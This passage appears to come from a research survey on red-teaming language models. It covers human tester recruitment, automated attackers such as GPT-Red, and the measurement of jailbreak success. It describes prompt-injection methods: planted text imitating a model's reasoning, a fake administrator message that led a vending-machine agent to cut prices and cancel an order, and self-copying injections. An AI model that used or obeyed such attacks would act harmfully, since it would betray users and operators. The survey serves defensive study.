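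Two annotators then rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. When an attack targeted a group, the annotators usually belonged to it. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged conversations about public affairs. If the two ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then judged it as well.

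Group membership affected the judgements. Members of the targeted group found that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50 per cent of cases, against 41 per cent for outsiders. For the stereotype rule, the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. For both rules together, members found violations in 45 per cent of cases, but the outsiders' rate is 30 per cent in the paper's text and 39 per cent in a table, so the size of the overall gap is uncertain. Members objected more often than outsiders to indirect references to their group and to supposedly positive stereotypes.

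Who made the attack mattered much less than who judged it. Weidinger and colleagues assigned half the attacks on each group to its members and half to outsiders, and found no significant difference in success. Their results support choosing judges from the affected group, but not choosing attackers that way.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for also recruiting people who are stereotyped as attackers. The researchers worked with 20 students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, whom many South Koreans regard as inferior to people from the capital's prestigious universities. They warned applicants about offensive content, asked about their experience of the stereotype and excluded seven who showed signs of trauma. After a 20-minute introduction, participants spent 45 minutes attacking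 a chatbot, usually ChatGPT. They could adapt ready-made prompts, and they logged each conversation with a rating and a reason.

Participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful, 16 as failures and 14 as ambiguous. Many drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had the chatbot play a parent from a competitive neighbourhood who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then disparages him to a friend. Participants believed that outsiders would not have known which follow-up questions to ask.

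They may be right, but the study had no outsiders for comparison, and the participants graded their own attacks. The DeepMind exercise is a better test, and it found no advantage for insiders. But it compared only success rates, so it could have missed a difference in the kinds of stereotype that insiders and outsiders exposed.

### What the work costs the testers

Kim and colleagues gave participants psychological questionnaires before and after the task. Distress and negative feelings each rose by about one standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect. Participants became more conscious of stigma and thought less highly of their group's standing, but their individual self-esteem did not change measurably. Five had reactions worrying enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support.

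Successful attacks could hurt participants because they took the chatbot's words for public opinion. One said it felt as if "the whole world is speaking to me". A man whose attacks all failed was also hurt, and felt ashamed of repeatedly trying to get the model to agree that he was inferior. Even so, 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and many were proud to be protecting others from the same treatment. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of making attacks from that of reading insults about one's own group. It also did not measure how long the distress lasted.

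In 2022, Anthropic's reviewers reported little distress, with an average rating of 0.31 for feeling upset on a scale from 0 to 4. But the ratings came from only 15 people, who could preview a conversation and skip it. The Korean participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay. They also had a break, a debriefing and access to counselling, but they couldn't choose a less painful subject.

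Matching testers to the group that a harm targets puts a burden on people whom the harm already affects. The evidence for matching is stronger for judging than for writing attacks, so organisers could let willing outsiders write most of the attacks and ask members of the group to judge a selection. Reading abuse can also be distressing, so the judges would still need a way to skip it.

### An experiment on the wording of instructions

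Feffer and colleagues also tested whether instructions change the results. They took five real sets of instructions written for human testers, including those from Anthropic's exercise and the Korean study. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest specified step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin.

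The attackers in this experiment were models, not people. A small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, read each version, wrote 100 attacks and refined them. The researchers aimed the attacks at five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged whether each attack succeeded.

| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
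|---|---|
| How specific the harm is | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of specificity varied with the type of harm and the target model. For autonomy and physical harm, success fell as the instructions became narrower. Success recovered at the narrowest level only for psychological harm, rising from 16.0 to 22.7 per cent. On GLM-5.2, success for physical harm fell from 13.9 per cent with broad requests to 5.3 per cent with narrow ones, probably because naming ricin triggered the model's safety training.

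Medium-length instructions did worst. Feffer and colleagues suggest that they restrict the attacker without helping it much, while short ones leave it free to use what it already knows and long ones give it material to work with. Examples may help because the attacker can imitate them, whereas a definition sets a boundary and may prompt a refusal.

The evidence on specificity is the strongest, because the researchers varied it deliberately. They only recorded length, examples and definitions afterwards. Whether a version had examples or a definition depended entirely on which of the five original texts it came from. Those texts also differ in other ways, and the large number of attacks (20,812) does not separate the effects of these differences.

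Feffer and colleagues conclude that the instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of target. In their statistical model, a typical change of target shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm by about 1.24. But all five targets came from two developers, so a more varied set might have widened the gap. The four properties in the table together explain only about 6 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The researchers found the same patterns when they repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, first as attacker and then as target.

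An organiser can't use these results to predict how people would respond. A person may skim long instructions, get bored, ignore an example or think of something that happened at work. People are also unlikely to refuse a task because its definition of harm resembles a forbidden request. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations are no substitute for research with human testers. The finding applies more directly to automated testing, where a human still writes the instructions and a reported success rate is hard to interpret without those instructions.

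### Why so many tests use a single message

Many teams build datasets of attack prompts that others can reuse. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such datasets. Nineteen interviewees focused on single-turn tests, in which the tester sends one message and judges the reply.

Their accounts help explain why. Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, so they valued wide coverage and a high success rate. Some reused well-known datasets to compare their results fairly with earlier work, or because little else was available. Cost also mattered. One had run a competition with more than two million interactions, far too many for people to read.

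These reasons are practical, and none of them shows that a single message resembles ordinary use. Some interviewees made the same point, noting that a model may refuse a dangerous request at first but comply later in the conversation.

People who reuse a dataset usually adopt its definition of harm. One interviewee tested mostly for illegal suggestions because he considered them the "most important and most straightforward" category. Another, who built a dataset about stigma, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. None of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming, although one said that only a professional could judge instructions for making poison gas. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so company teams may work differently.

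### What the brief leaves out

Testers given an open brief can still cover a narrow range of topics. Weidinger and colleagues sorted about 14,800 conversations into twenty topics, drawing on their own exercise at DeepMind, Anthropic's exercise, the 2023 DEF CON contest, and real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. DeepMind's testers mostly covered the topics named in their instructions, such as stereotypes about women, racism and medicine. Anthropic's testers had a much looser brief, but their conversations clustered around crime, malicious requests and sexual stories.

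None of the three exercises closely resembled the users' complaints. Advice and recommendations made up 30 per cent of the conversations users flagged, but only 0.5 per cent of Anthropic's, 0.4 per cent of DEF CON's and 1.3 per cent of DeepMind's. The sorting may partly reflect differences in writing style. Users can also flag only problems they notice, and someone given plausible but wrong medical advice may not notice the error.

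Testers mainly find the kinds of problems their brief names, and if it names few, they find whatever they happen to think of. A low count of problems in a category may therefore mean only that nobody looked there. To learn how a chatbot handles chest pain, the organisers would have to include chest pain in the brief. They would also have to ask testers to describe the symptoms as a patient would, without steering the model towards a mistake, and to record whether they would call an ambulance after the conversation.

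## How automated attackers search for failures

Most published methods for red teaming language models now use a program to write the attacks. A person still sets the goal, but the program can try hundreds of wordings in the time a person needs for a few. Developers can also train the target model on the attacks that work.

### The loop and its early versions

Automated attackers mostly follow the same loop, which Purpura and colleagues describe in their survey. An attacker, usually a language model, writes an input, and the target answers it. A judge, often another model, scores the answer. The attacker then uses the score to revise the input and tries again.

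*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an early DeepMind paper, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights. The researchers began without a revision step, giving Gopher itself the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and letting it continue until they had half a million different questions. The chatbot answered them all, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text flagged 3.7 per cent of the replies.

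The researchers then trained the attacker to ask more productive questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and training adjusts its weights so that it earns more. Here the reward rose with the offensiveness of the chatbot's reply. An attacker trained on that reward alone tends to repeat one successful trick, so the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The quantity they minimised was

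*L* = (1 − *α*) *L*<sub>reward</sub> + *α* *D*<sub>KL</sub>

where *L*<sub>reward</sub> falls as the attacker earns more, *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far its token probabilities have moved from where they started, and *α* sets the weight of the penalty. With *α* at 0.3, more than 40 per cent of the questions drew an offensive reply. But 78 per cent of them contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had found that asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well. With *α* at 0.4, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those that paid human attackers had written for an earlier dataset.

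Researchers soon built attackers that revise their prompts. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) recount the main steps in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. In PAIR, from 2023, the attacker reads the target's reply and rewrites its prompt. TAP explores several rewrites at once in a branching tree and drops the weak ones. Crescendo opens a conversation with innocent questions and then escalates. All three need only the ordinary chat interface. In MART, the attacker and the target adapt to each other over several rounds.

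These methods are now parts of larger tools. Dheekonda and his co-authors at Dreadnode, a company that makes such tools, built an agent that takes a goal in plain language and chooses from more than 45 kinds of attack. In their trial on Meta's Llama Scout model, about 85 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

### GPT-Red's threat model and query tool

The largest documented attacker is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026 and keeps for internal use. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a simpler attacker that OpenAI had already trained to find weaknesses in its browser agent.

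GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. In a typical scenario, the target is an agent working for a user, and the attacker is allowed to change one thing the agent will read, such as a search result or the body of an email. In some scenarios it can instead change a few ordinary files. It is not allowed to edit the user's instruction files or change how a tool works. It usually has access to the user's latest message and the text its attack will replace. Its goal might be to make the agent send simulated private data to an outsider, run untrusted code or delete a directory. OpenAI also trained it on "direct" injections, in which the user's own message is meant to override the developer's instructions.

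GPT-Red can test drafts of an attack on the target before submitting one. It writes a draft to a file and calls the defender_model tool, which inserts the draft in the permitted place, runs the target from that point and returns what the target did, sometimes with the probability it gave each token. GPT-Red then edits the file and tries again. It can also write code that tests many variants at once. In one exercise, it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

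Wallace and colleagues tested an attacker that had no special training. With the same number of queries, it succeeded more often when it could learn from its earlier attempts than when it started afresh each time, especially when it had many queries.

In this threat model, the attacker has more information than most criminals do. A scammer normally can't read the user's latest message or watch the assistant's actions, though he can practice attacks on his own account with the same product.

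### Training by self-play

GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. OpenAI trained it alongside a varied group of target models, called defenders. Each round has seven steps:

1. The training software picks a task, such as a coding job with its files, and a defender.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go and gives the attacker a goal.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits one attack.
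4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The software inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The software calculates a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

When the attacker plants text in a document or webpage, it earns its reward by reaching its goal within the limits. The defender has to ignore the planted instructions and still complete the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing to work. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker trains to raise that score, and the defender trains to lower it.

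The validity check stops the attacker from succeeding by changing something that a real outsider could not reach. Part of the check is ordinary code that tests the attack's length and format, and part relies on language models. In jailbreak tasks, it also rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation or that already contain the harmful material and merely ask for a translation.

Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous rules. In one training task, the developer's instructions banned emoji, symbols and pictograms. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading code would count as a violation. An ambiguous rule is worth fixing, but this kind of failure gives little evidence about whether the model is safe.

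OpenAI, like DeepMind, had a problem with repetition. When it trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged the attacker to probe each one. In a run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

### People against programs

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios from a public contest. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe the contest in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Its 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. In most scenarios, an attack had to make an agent do something harmful without showing any sign of it in its reply to the user. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. According to the company's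 announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and the human testers in 13 per cent.

Some of this large gap may come from unequal effort. Contestants chose which models to attack, and GPT-5.1 joined only for the last wave of the contest and received fewer attempts than the others. Contestants could also test drafts before submitting them, so the query tool gave GPT-Red only a partial advantage. Still, GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did much better with the tool.

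Wallace and colleagues add that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. One of GPT-Red's strongest methods is to plant text that imitates the target's private reasoning, so that the target continues from it as though it had written the text itself. The contestants had already used the same idea, and Dziemian and colleagues found that it was their most successful strategy, though OpenAI presents it as a new class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red found.

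GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false information to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, said it was "very, very good at finding exactly what will work".

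In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compared people's manual attacks with attacks by programs they wrote. The study covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. The challenges were on Crucible, a public site that Dreadnode runs, and many involved extracting a secret string from a chatbot. The success rate was 69.5 per cent for automated approaches and 47.6 per cent for manual ones.

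These rates count one person's work on one challenge as a success if the person ever solved it. Only 1.97 per cent of individual attempts succeeded. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, so the comparison partly measures persistence. One automated session failed 613 times before it extracted the contents of a hidden database table. Mulla and colleagues think a person would have abandoned that approach after a few dozen tries.

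The study also could not separate the effect of automation from that of the people who chose to use it, since those who can write an attack program may be more skilled or more determined. Only 347 cases involved automation, where a case is one person working on one challenge. Mulla and colleagues counted 187 of these as automated even though the person also worked by hand. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time, against 76.9 per cent for the purely automated ones. The researchers inferred who was using a program from the timing and content of the messages, and they probably mislabelled some manual work as automated.

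People who succeeded by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solutions. The gap is partly because few people bother to automate an easy challenge.

Crucible simulates reasonably well an outsider who wants one particular secret from a chatbot and can send it unlimited messages. Software can check the answer exactly, which makes the task well suited to automated search. But many of the challenges ran on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, which are now several generations old. The results also can't show whether programs are better at finding harms that people would dispute, or harms to a user who isn't trying to extract a secret.

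### Training on the attacks

Once GPT-Red was a strong attacker, OpenAI used its injections to adversarially train GPT-5.6, the company's newest model in July 2026. A model trained this way may learn to resist only the attacks it has seen. Wallace and colleagues say that this happens easily with fixed collections of attacks, because such collections are small and repetitive. Self-play reduces the risk, since the attacker has to find new attacks whenever the defender improves. In the researchers' experiments, defenders became more robust when they trained against an attacker that was also learning than against one that stayed the same.

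The researchers kept some material out of GPT-5.6's training to find out whether it had learned more than a list of attacks. They ranked one set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and every task in which an agent writes code.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result | Source |
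|---|---|---|
| Attacks and tasks kept out of training | Resisted more than 50% and up to 89%, depending on the set | Wallace and colleagues |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded | Wallace and colleagues |
| Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 | Wallace and colleagues |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded | OpenAI |
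| Human attacks from the contest | None succeeded | Wallace and colleagues |

GPT-5.6 is clearly much harder to attack than its predecessors. OpenAI checked that this wasn't simply because the model refuses more, and found no loss of ordinary abilities. But its results depend heavily on the test. The 0.05 per cent figure is for attacks by the same attacker that helped to train it. On the hardest of the sets kept out of training, a large share of attacks still worked. The figure of under 4 per cent can't be compared with GPT-Red's 84 per cent success on GPT-5.1, because it counts single attempts and the 84 per cent counts scenarios. That test also left out the other safeguards that a product puts around the model, which would block some attacks.

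The perfect score against human attacks is less impressive than it looks, because the contestants wrote those attacks for older models, and a fixed set of attacks gets easier to resist with time. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, Claude Opus 4.5, which had been in the contest, already resisted 97.5 per cent of them. They also point to earlier defences that were reported to stop every attack but failed once attackers adapted to them.

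In several of these tests, GPT-Red attacked models that had been trained against it, so an attacker that uses different methods might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had since found prompt injections that copy themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In simulations, agents that read such an injection copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI plans to train future models against these injections too.

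In addition to GPT-Red, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 describes a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work for many different harmful requests. The search used more than 700,000 GPU hours, and OpenAI planned to continue it after release. OpenAI also used human experts and outside testers.

A search can guide repairs better if it also records why an attack worked. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that most automated methods save only the successful attack. If the attack later fails, testers cannot tell whether the weakness has gone or the wording no longer suits the task. The paper introduces a program that must state a hypothesis, and the evidence that would refute it, before it writes an attack. One such hypothesis is that a coding agent will make a series of edits that each look routine but together remove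 a project's security check.

Mao and colleagues tested the program on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running three different models. On new tasks, the program's attacks succeeded 47.0 per cent of the time with one attempt per task, compared with 32.8 per cent for the best rival method. They then wrote defences aimed at the conditions the program had identified. On one of their three sets of tasks, these defences cut attack success by 41 percentage points, about 14 more than the best general-purpose defence.

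Their work also shows that success during a search can be misleading. When they removed the part of the program that reviews its hypotheses, the success rate during the search fell only from 74.0 to 72.5 per cent, but the success rate on new tasks fell by almost 18 points.

### What the search is looking for

All these programs look for inputs that make a model break a rule. They need a goal set in advance and a judge that can recognise success, and they will also exploit the judge's mistakes. This method works well for failures such as a leaked password or a deleted directory. But if a person with chest pain gets an accurate answer to a vague question and stays at home, the model has broken no rule, and a judge that reads only its answer would record no failure. Developers could add a rule that the model must ask about other symptoms, but they would first have to discover that people leave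 them out.

Training also makes an attacker's questions less like those ordinary people ask. DeepMind's first half million questions came from a model not yet trained to provoke offensive replies, and some innocent questions still drew them. In other tests, Perez and colleagues found that the chatbot gave out real hospital phone numbers as its own. The 3.7 per cent failure rate from the first set gives a rough idea of how the chatbot handled casual questions, while the rate of over 40 per cent after training mostly reflects how good the attacker had become. Dziemian and colleagues likewise warn against treating their contest's success rates as a measure of security in real use.

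Long conversations are another gap. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, image-based attacks, and jailbreaks. The contest allowed only one turn, so GPT-Red's lead over the contestants doesn't show that it would also lead in longer exchanges. Purpura and colleagues cite a study in which human panels were much better than automated methods at multi-turn attacks, though researchers have since developed better methods, including Crescendo.

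OpenAI plans more training of this kind, which should help GPT-Red find ways for a persistent attacker to gradually overcome a model's refusals. The training would not make GPT-Red good at simulating someone with chest pain who forgets or downplays a symptom.

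## How attack success is judged and counted

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. GPT-Red's rates against GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 were hard to compare because OpenAI counted scenarios for one and single attempts for the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons have problems of this kind and explains when two rates can fairly be compared.

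### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, compare a success rate to the survival rate in a medical trial. Doctors observe the patients in the trial, but they want to know how a treatment would work for patients in general. Likewise, a red team tries a limited set of attacks in order to learn how vulnerable a system is. The rate it reports is an estimate of an underlying probability, and that probability has no definite value until the team has fixed three things:

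- the success criterion, which settles whether a given answer to a given request counts as a failure of the system;
- the distribution of goals, meaning what attackers might ask for and how often they would ask for each thing;
- the conditions of attack, such as the attacker's access, information, resources and number of tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues call the three together a probabilistic threat model. Write *s*(*R*, *P*) = 1 when response *R* to request *P* meets the success criterion. For an attacker with a single try, the probability to be estimated is

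*α* = Pr[*s*(*R*, *P*) = 1]

where *P* comes from the distribution of goals and the system produces *R* under the stated conditions. In practice nobody has a perfect criterion or the full distribution. The team has a judge *J*, which makes mistakes, and a list of *n* requests, so what it reports is

ASR = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *J*(*R<sub>i</sub>*, *P<sub>i</sub>*)

Two attack success rates can be used to rank systems or attacks only if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this requirement, however many patients it enrolled. The second is measurement validity, which is close to what psychologists call construct validity. Each rate must accurately measure the probability it stands for, so the requests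 must represent the intended goals and the judge must apply the intended criterion.

### Counting repeated tries

Despite its name, an attack success rate in the jailbreak literature is usually a share of goals. A goal, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, often counts as achieved if any one of several tries works. If each try has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

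1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

Chouldechova and colleagues found an uneven comparison in a 2023 paper on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The paper reported 89 per cent success for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31 per cent for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control the model's random sampling, while GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the request. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 answers to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, while GCG got one answer. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98 per cent of the time.

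Chouldechova and colleagues separated the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. They gave the same 100 harmful requests to the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat and drew 49 answers to each request under each of 49 settings. When they counted single answers, the success rate stayed at about 20 per cent at all but the highest temperatures. When they counted a request as successful if any of its 49 answers succeeded, the rate rose with temperature. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others, and over 49 tries even a slight chance per answer gives a substantial chance of at least one success. Most of the advantage that the 2023 paper found in certain settings therefore came from combining them with many tries.

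In one experiment, researchers sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests from an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods. They used no jailbreak and drew 50 answers to each request at a temperature of 2. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a successful attack. In the earlier evaluation, the best method had reached 88 per cent on this model with about 50 tries, and most of the others had stayed below 60 per cent. The judges were not identical, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a new jailbreak that gets 50 tries should have to beat 50 repetitions of the plain request, and few papers make this comparison.

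The success rate over many tries can't be calculated from the rate for one try alone, because it also depends on how the chance of success varies between prompts. Suppose 2 per cent of single tries succeed and an attacker gets 50 tries at each prompt. If every prompt has the same 2 per cent chance, the attacker succeeds on 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 per cent, of prompts. If instead every try succeeds on 2 per cent of prompts and none succeeds on the rest, the attacker still succeeds on only 2 per cent. If one prompt in ten has a 20 per cent chance and the others have none, the attacker succeeds on about 10 per cent. A test with one try per prompt would give the same result in all three cases.

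Real models seem to fall between the extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses experiments in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law in the number of tries. It would fall much faster, exponentially, if every prompt had the same chance of success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats each prompt's chance of success as unknown and models how these chances are distributed. Estimating that distribution requires several answers to each prompt, which many tests never collect.

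The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna 7B, a small open model. One rewrites the request repeatedly and could get up to 25 answers from the model. The other, DeepInception, wraps the request in a science-fiction story with several layers and got one answer. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five answers, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They also cut it from five separate searches to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

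Conversely, a success rate per attempt can make a breakable system look safe. In the public contest on prompt injection, Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes, about 3 per cent of attempts. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent, yet contestants broke all 13 models. An attacker who can retry freely cares more about whether an attack ever works than about how many attempts fail first.

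### Requests that are not harmful

A success rate is also misleading if complying with the requests would do no harm. The 160 requests in the evaluation of 17 jailbreaks were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, they succeeded 31 to 52 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found some that the policies could not reasonably be read to forbid, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully.

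They examined the ten requests about political activities most closely, because the evaluation had reported success rates above 80 per cent in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under OpenAI's policy at the time, complying would clearly have been a violation for one request, borderline for seven and clearly harmless for two. Many requests only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign materials, so it could answer "yes" without writing any.

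Comparisons between kinds of harm are doubtful for a similar reason. If the requests about crime are blunt and those about hate speech are subtle, a difference in attack success may reflect only how hard each set was to refuse. The comparison makes sense if each set is a fair sample of what users ask, but Chouldechova and colleagues note that dataset builders often choose requests by rather arbitrary rules of thumb.

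### How judge errors distort the rate

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the answers with three judges. A keyword judge counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier gave each answer a risk score. The third judge, the language model Qwen3 30B, used the published StrongREJECT scheme to label each answer as a refusal or not and to rate how specific and convincing it was.

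| Attack | Keyword judge | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into little-spoken languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Layered science-fiction story (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to two judges and the worst according to the third, Qwen3. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. Qwen3 was therefore probably closer to the truth. However, the disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, and nobody in this study checked Qwen3's accuracy against human labels.

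A fairly accurate judge can still produce a very inaccurate failure rate when real failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 1 per cent of 10,000 answers, and the judge catches 90 per cent of failures but wrongly flags 5 per cent of good answers. The judge therefore flags 90 of the 100 bad answers and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. The reported failure rate is 585 in 10,000, or 5.85 per cent, which is nearly six times the true rate, and only about 15 per cent of the flagged answers are real failures.

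If the judge's error rates are known, the calculation can be reversed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that epidemiologists have applied to imperfect medical tests since 1978. In terms of failures, it is

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

which here gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, the correct 1 per cent.

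The correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 4 per cent, the same 5.85 per cent implies a true failure rate of about 2.2 per cent, and if it is 6 per cent, the estimate falls below zero. People have to estimate the judge's error rates by labelling a sample of answers themselves, and even 1,000 good answers would leave a margin of about 1.4 points on a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The true failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 2.6 per cent. Lee and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the human-labelled sample and the test. Running the judge on more answers reduces only the uncertainty from the test.

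The labelled answers also have to resemble the ones in the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 264 harmful requests and eleven jailbreaks. (MLCommons is an industry and academic consortium that runs AI benchmarks.) The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 per cent without jailbreaks to 18.65 per cent with them. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 16.4 per cent of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of safe answers. Those error rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge that flags 37.9 per cent of safe answers would report at least that much for any system. Applying the formula to 18.65 per cent gives an impossible minus 42 per cent or so. The answers that people labelled were probably harder to judge than the typical answer in the benchmark. Maple and colleagues warn against reading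 their rates as precise.

A judge can reverse the ranking of two systems if it makes different errors on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each system's answers correctly. But it reports a failure rate of 60 per cent for one and 46 per cent for the other, because its mistakes on the first are mostly false alarms and its mistakes on the second are mostly misses. Such errors may also explain a reversal in an earlier study that they cite. A rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64 and 36 per cent.

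### What overall accuracy conceals

Researchers usually validate a judge by how often it agrees with people or with a stronger model. When most answers are refusals, a judge can agree often while missing nearly every successful attack. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that small judges, with 7 to 9 billion weights, agreed with a frontier model on nearly four fifths of answers but under-reported jailbreak success more than twentyfold. They tended to classify compliant answers as evasive, especially when the request was framed as fiction or written in the past tense.

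*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six widely used judges on the same human-labelled answers. One of the two datasets contained 330 answers with no outright refusals, of which people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark classified 85.5 per cent of the 330 answers correctly, but only 64.7 per cent of its flags were correct. Mu's figures imply that it flagged 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 jailbreaks. Its total of 85 is close to the human count of 73 only because the wrong flags and missed jailbreaks partly cancel out, and they may not do so with a different attack.

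The best of the six, JADES, breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. It wrongly judged 3.9 per cent of the unsuccessful answers in this dataset to be successful. Its developers created the other dataset, but JADES came first on both, so the result doesn't depend on a test they designed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion, that judges do little better than chance on answers produced by attacks. But its human labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This excluded most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the result applies to the difficult cases and not to a judge's accuracy over a whole test. It does suggest that using several judges will not solve the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

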